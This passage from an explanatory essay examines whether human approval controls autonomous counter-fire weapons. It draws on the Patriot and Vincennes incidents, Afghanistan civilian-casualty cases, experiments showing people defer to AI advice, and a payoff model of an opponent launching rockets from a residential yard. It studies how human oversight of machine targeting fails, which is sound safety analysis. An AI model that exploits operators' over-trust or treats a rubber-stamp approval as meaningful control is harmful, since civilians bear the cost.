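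Human operators did limit the damage. Scharre says they quickly regained control and halted the system once they realised it was misbehaving. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft, because the failures behind the loss of the Tornado would probably have happened again. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible, because the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. The Army has since corrected the equipment and the training.

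The Patriot record is therefore better evidence that people can stop a weapon after a mistake than that they will prevent the mistake. With 8 expected deaths in the yard, stopping the weapon after one shot would come too late for most of the victims, though it could save people in the next building the opponent used. Someone would also have to notice the mistake, which is easier when an aircraft is missing than when no one observed the strike.

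People can also reject a machine's output when it is right. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Control before the trigger

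CNA argues that debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on the moment of firing. It analysed civilian deaths and injuries caused by US forces in Afghanistan and found that about half resulted from misidentification, in which troops misjudged civilians to be a threat and deliberately fired at them.

In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four figures digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a spot that attackers had used before. The soldiers had been attacked every day for the previous week and expected another attack. One figure seemed to have a weapon slung over its back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others. The victims were between 6 and 17 years old and had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles. An opponent could deliberately create the same expectation by attacking from one place day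 after day, although nobody had set a trap in this case.

Having more time to decide doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours as they approached an American team and then moved away until they were 12 kilometres from it. Analysts studying the video elsewhere told the crew that children were present. This information should have prevented the attack, but the crew didn't pass it on to the team on the ground, which had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and stopped only when the pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

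CNA proposes making some of the judgements earlier. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation. It also considered alternatives in advance, such as placing snipers where they could reduce the need for artillery or air strikes. Troops then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. CNA reports that the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or the safety of its troops. Several things changed at once, so the figures don't show how much each measure contributed.

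CNA also warns against judging a weapon by the quality of its video. During one period in Afghanistan, drone strikes caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by piloted aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution video and precise weapons. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, as in Uruzgan. A counter-fire operator with live video of the yard could have the same problem if the people who knew the building was occupied worked in another office.

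People can exercise judgement early, for example by drawing a no-fire area around the apartment building. Someone who does this weeks before an attack has more control than an operator who first sees the coordinates while rockets are landing.

### Experiments with advice from machines

Real attacks rarely show what the operator would have decided without the machine, so researchers have turned to experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

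People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Some of these switches corrected a wrong answer, so the percentages aren't error rates. The pattern suggests that a short introduction to a system could make an operator trust it more without teaching the operator when to doubt it.

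In the closest recent test of military personnel, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for civilians.

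Those percentages understate the problem because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis included people who had agreed with the advice from the start. It may have counted some of them as rejecting the advice.

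The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study can't establish this because they took the test three years after the civilians and were already better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

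People deferred far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two simulated drone-strike experiments with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images in a row for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember how it had been marked, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile.

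The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, respectively. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children. Most participants weren't soldiers, and the task was nothing like a real military procedure, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge.

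The two tasks differ in many ways, but whether people had evidence of their own to check probably matters a good deal for the launcher case. In the easier plane rounds, people could compare the plane with a guide, and most who received wrong advice kept their own answer. In the drone experiments, they had only an uncertain memory, and most changed their answer. An operator without independent evidence is more like the drone participants. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might do better if they had to think before seeing the AI's recommendation, or saw it only when they asked. A counter-fire operator would usually have no chance to do either, because the alarm and the coordinates arrive together.

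These experiments tested whether people could catch a false identification, so they are better evidence about decoys and spoofing than about provocation. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, which is sensible. It would be just as sensible to trust a well-tested radar that located a launcher in the yard, so an operator whose trust was fully justified could still fire.

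*Robots in the moral loop* comes closer to testing the moral judgement that a provocation requires. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then used a five-point scale to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

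Every cadet heard the recommendations in the same order, and no group answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds without the recommendations. Even so, the result suggests that what a counter-fire console displays could influence an operator's moral judgement. A screen that showed only the soldiers at risk from the next rocket would probably encourage approval. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, which here would mean showing the danger to both the residents and the base.

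### Approving a shot at the yard

Suppose the operator sees only a point of origin, a confirmed rocket track and a button. The operator then has no more information than the machine and can't tell the yard from an empty field. An operator who refused some shots out of general unease would have much the same effect as a weapon that randomly withheld fire, and the opponent would still benefit from using the yard.

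Human approval is more useful if the operator can see the site. When no residents are visible, a camera might still show washing on the balconies or bicycles by the door. A person can recognise these as signs that people live there, even if nobody thought to program the weapon to look for them.

The worked example shows how much this could help. Suppose the weapon follows Rule A, the yard has 8 expected deaths, and an operator with a good view refuses 90% of the shots there. Expected deaths per launch fall from 8 to 0.8. The opponent gains 3 when the operator refuses and 5 when the operator approves, so its average gain is

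$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.2.$$

This payoff is less than the 5 the attacker gets from provoking an unsupervised weapon, but much better than the −3 it can expect in the open field. The operator saves most of the residents, but the attacker still has a reason to launch from the yard.

A view of the situation is little use to an operator who isn't free to refuse approval. Petrov had to depart from his instructions in order to report a malfunction, and an owner shouldn't rely on finding an operator who would do the same. If standing orders require the operator to approve an attack on every confirmed launcher, the operator is carrying out Rule A by hand.

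Accounts differ on the role of human judgement in Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. The software helps identify suspected fighters as possible targets. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike, which would have left them too little time to exercise judgement. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had made much of the judgement before an operator saw the recommendation.

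An owner can test whether human approval works as a safeguard by adding simulated launches from homes to a crew's training and counting how many shots the crew refuses. The exercises should also include launches from empty fields, because a crew that refused every shot would pass a test that used only homes. They should use the same screens and time limits as the real system, since people who can spot an occupied building in a classroom may miss it during an attack.

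### Time to look

The main objection to requiring human approval is that the launcher may escape while the operator is checking. Counter-fire already takes two or three minutes in the American example, so another minute of checking would let more launchers escape and fire again. Soldiers could die because an operator took time to check a building that turned out to be empty.

Armies are also trying to shorten the time available for decisions. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get target information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had taken before. Faster software could give people more time to check each target, but commanders may use that time to attack more targets instead. Scharre points out that human partners could improve a chess computer's play in slow games, but when they had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move,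 they added nothing and might even introduce errors.

Interception weakens the objection. When few rockets get through, the owner has less to lose by waiting, and the operator can spend longer looking or decide not to fire on the launcher. A base that has no interceptors, or has used them up on a large salvo, does not have that extra time.

Sometimes the owner can also check the target without delaying the shot. The American officer over Serbia made the crucial decision long after launch, with three seconds left. If a counter-fire rocket takes a minute to arrive and the operator can divert it, the operator can use that minute to examine the yard. This works only if a camera has a clear view, the link to the rocket holds, and there is somewhere harmless to send it. The officer had an empty field nearby, but there may not be one in a city.

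Because the opponent may try to jam the link, the owner has to decide in advance what the rocket does if it loses contact. If it continues to the launcher, an opponent who wants the residents dead has a reason to jam it. If it diverts, jamming protects the launcher, but the residents survive too.
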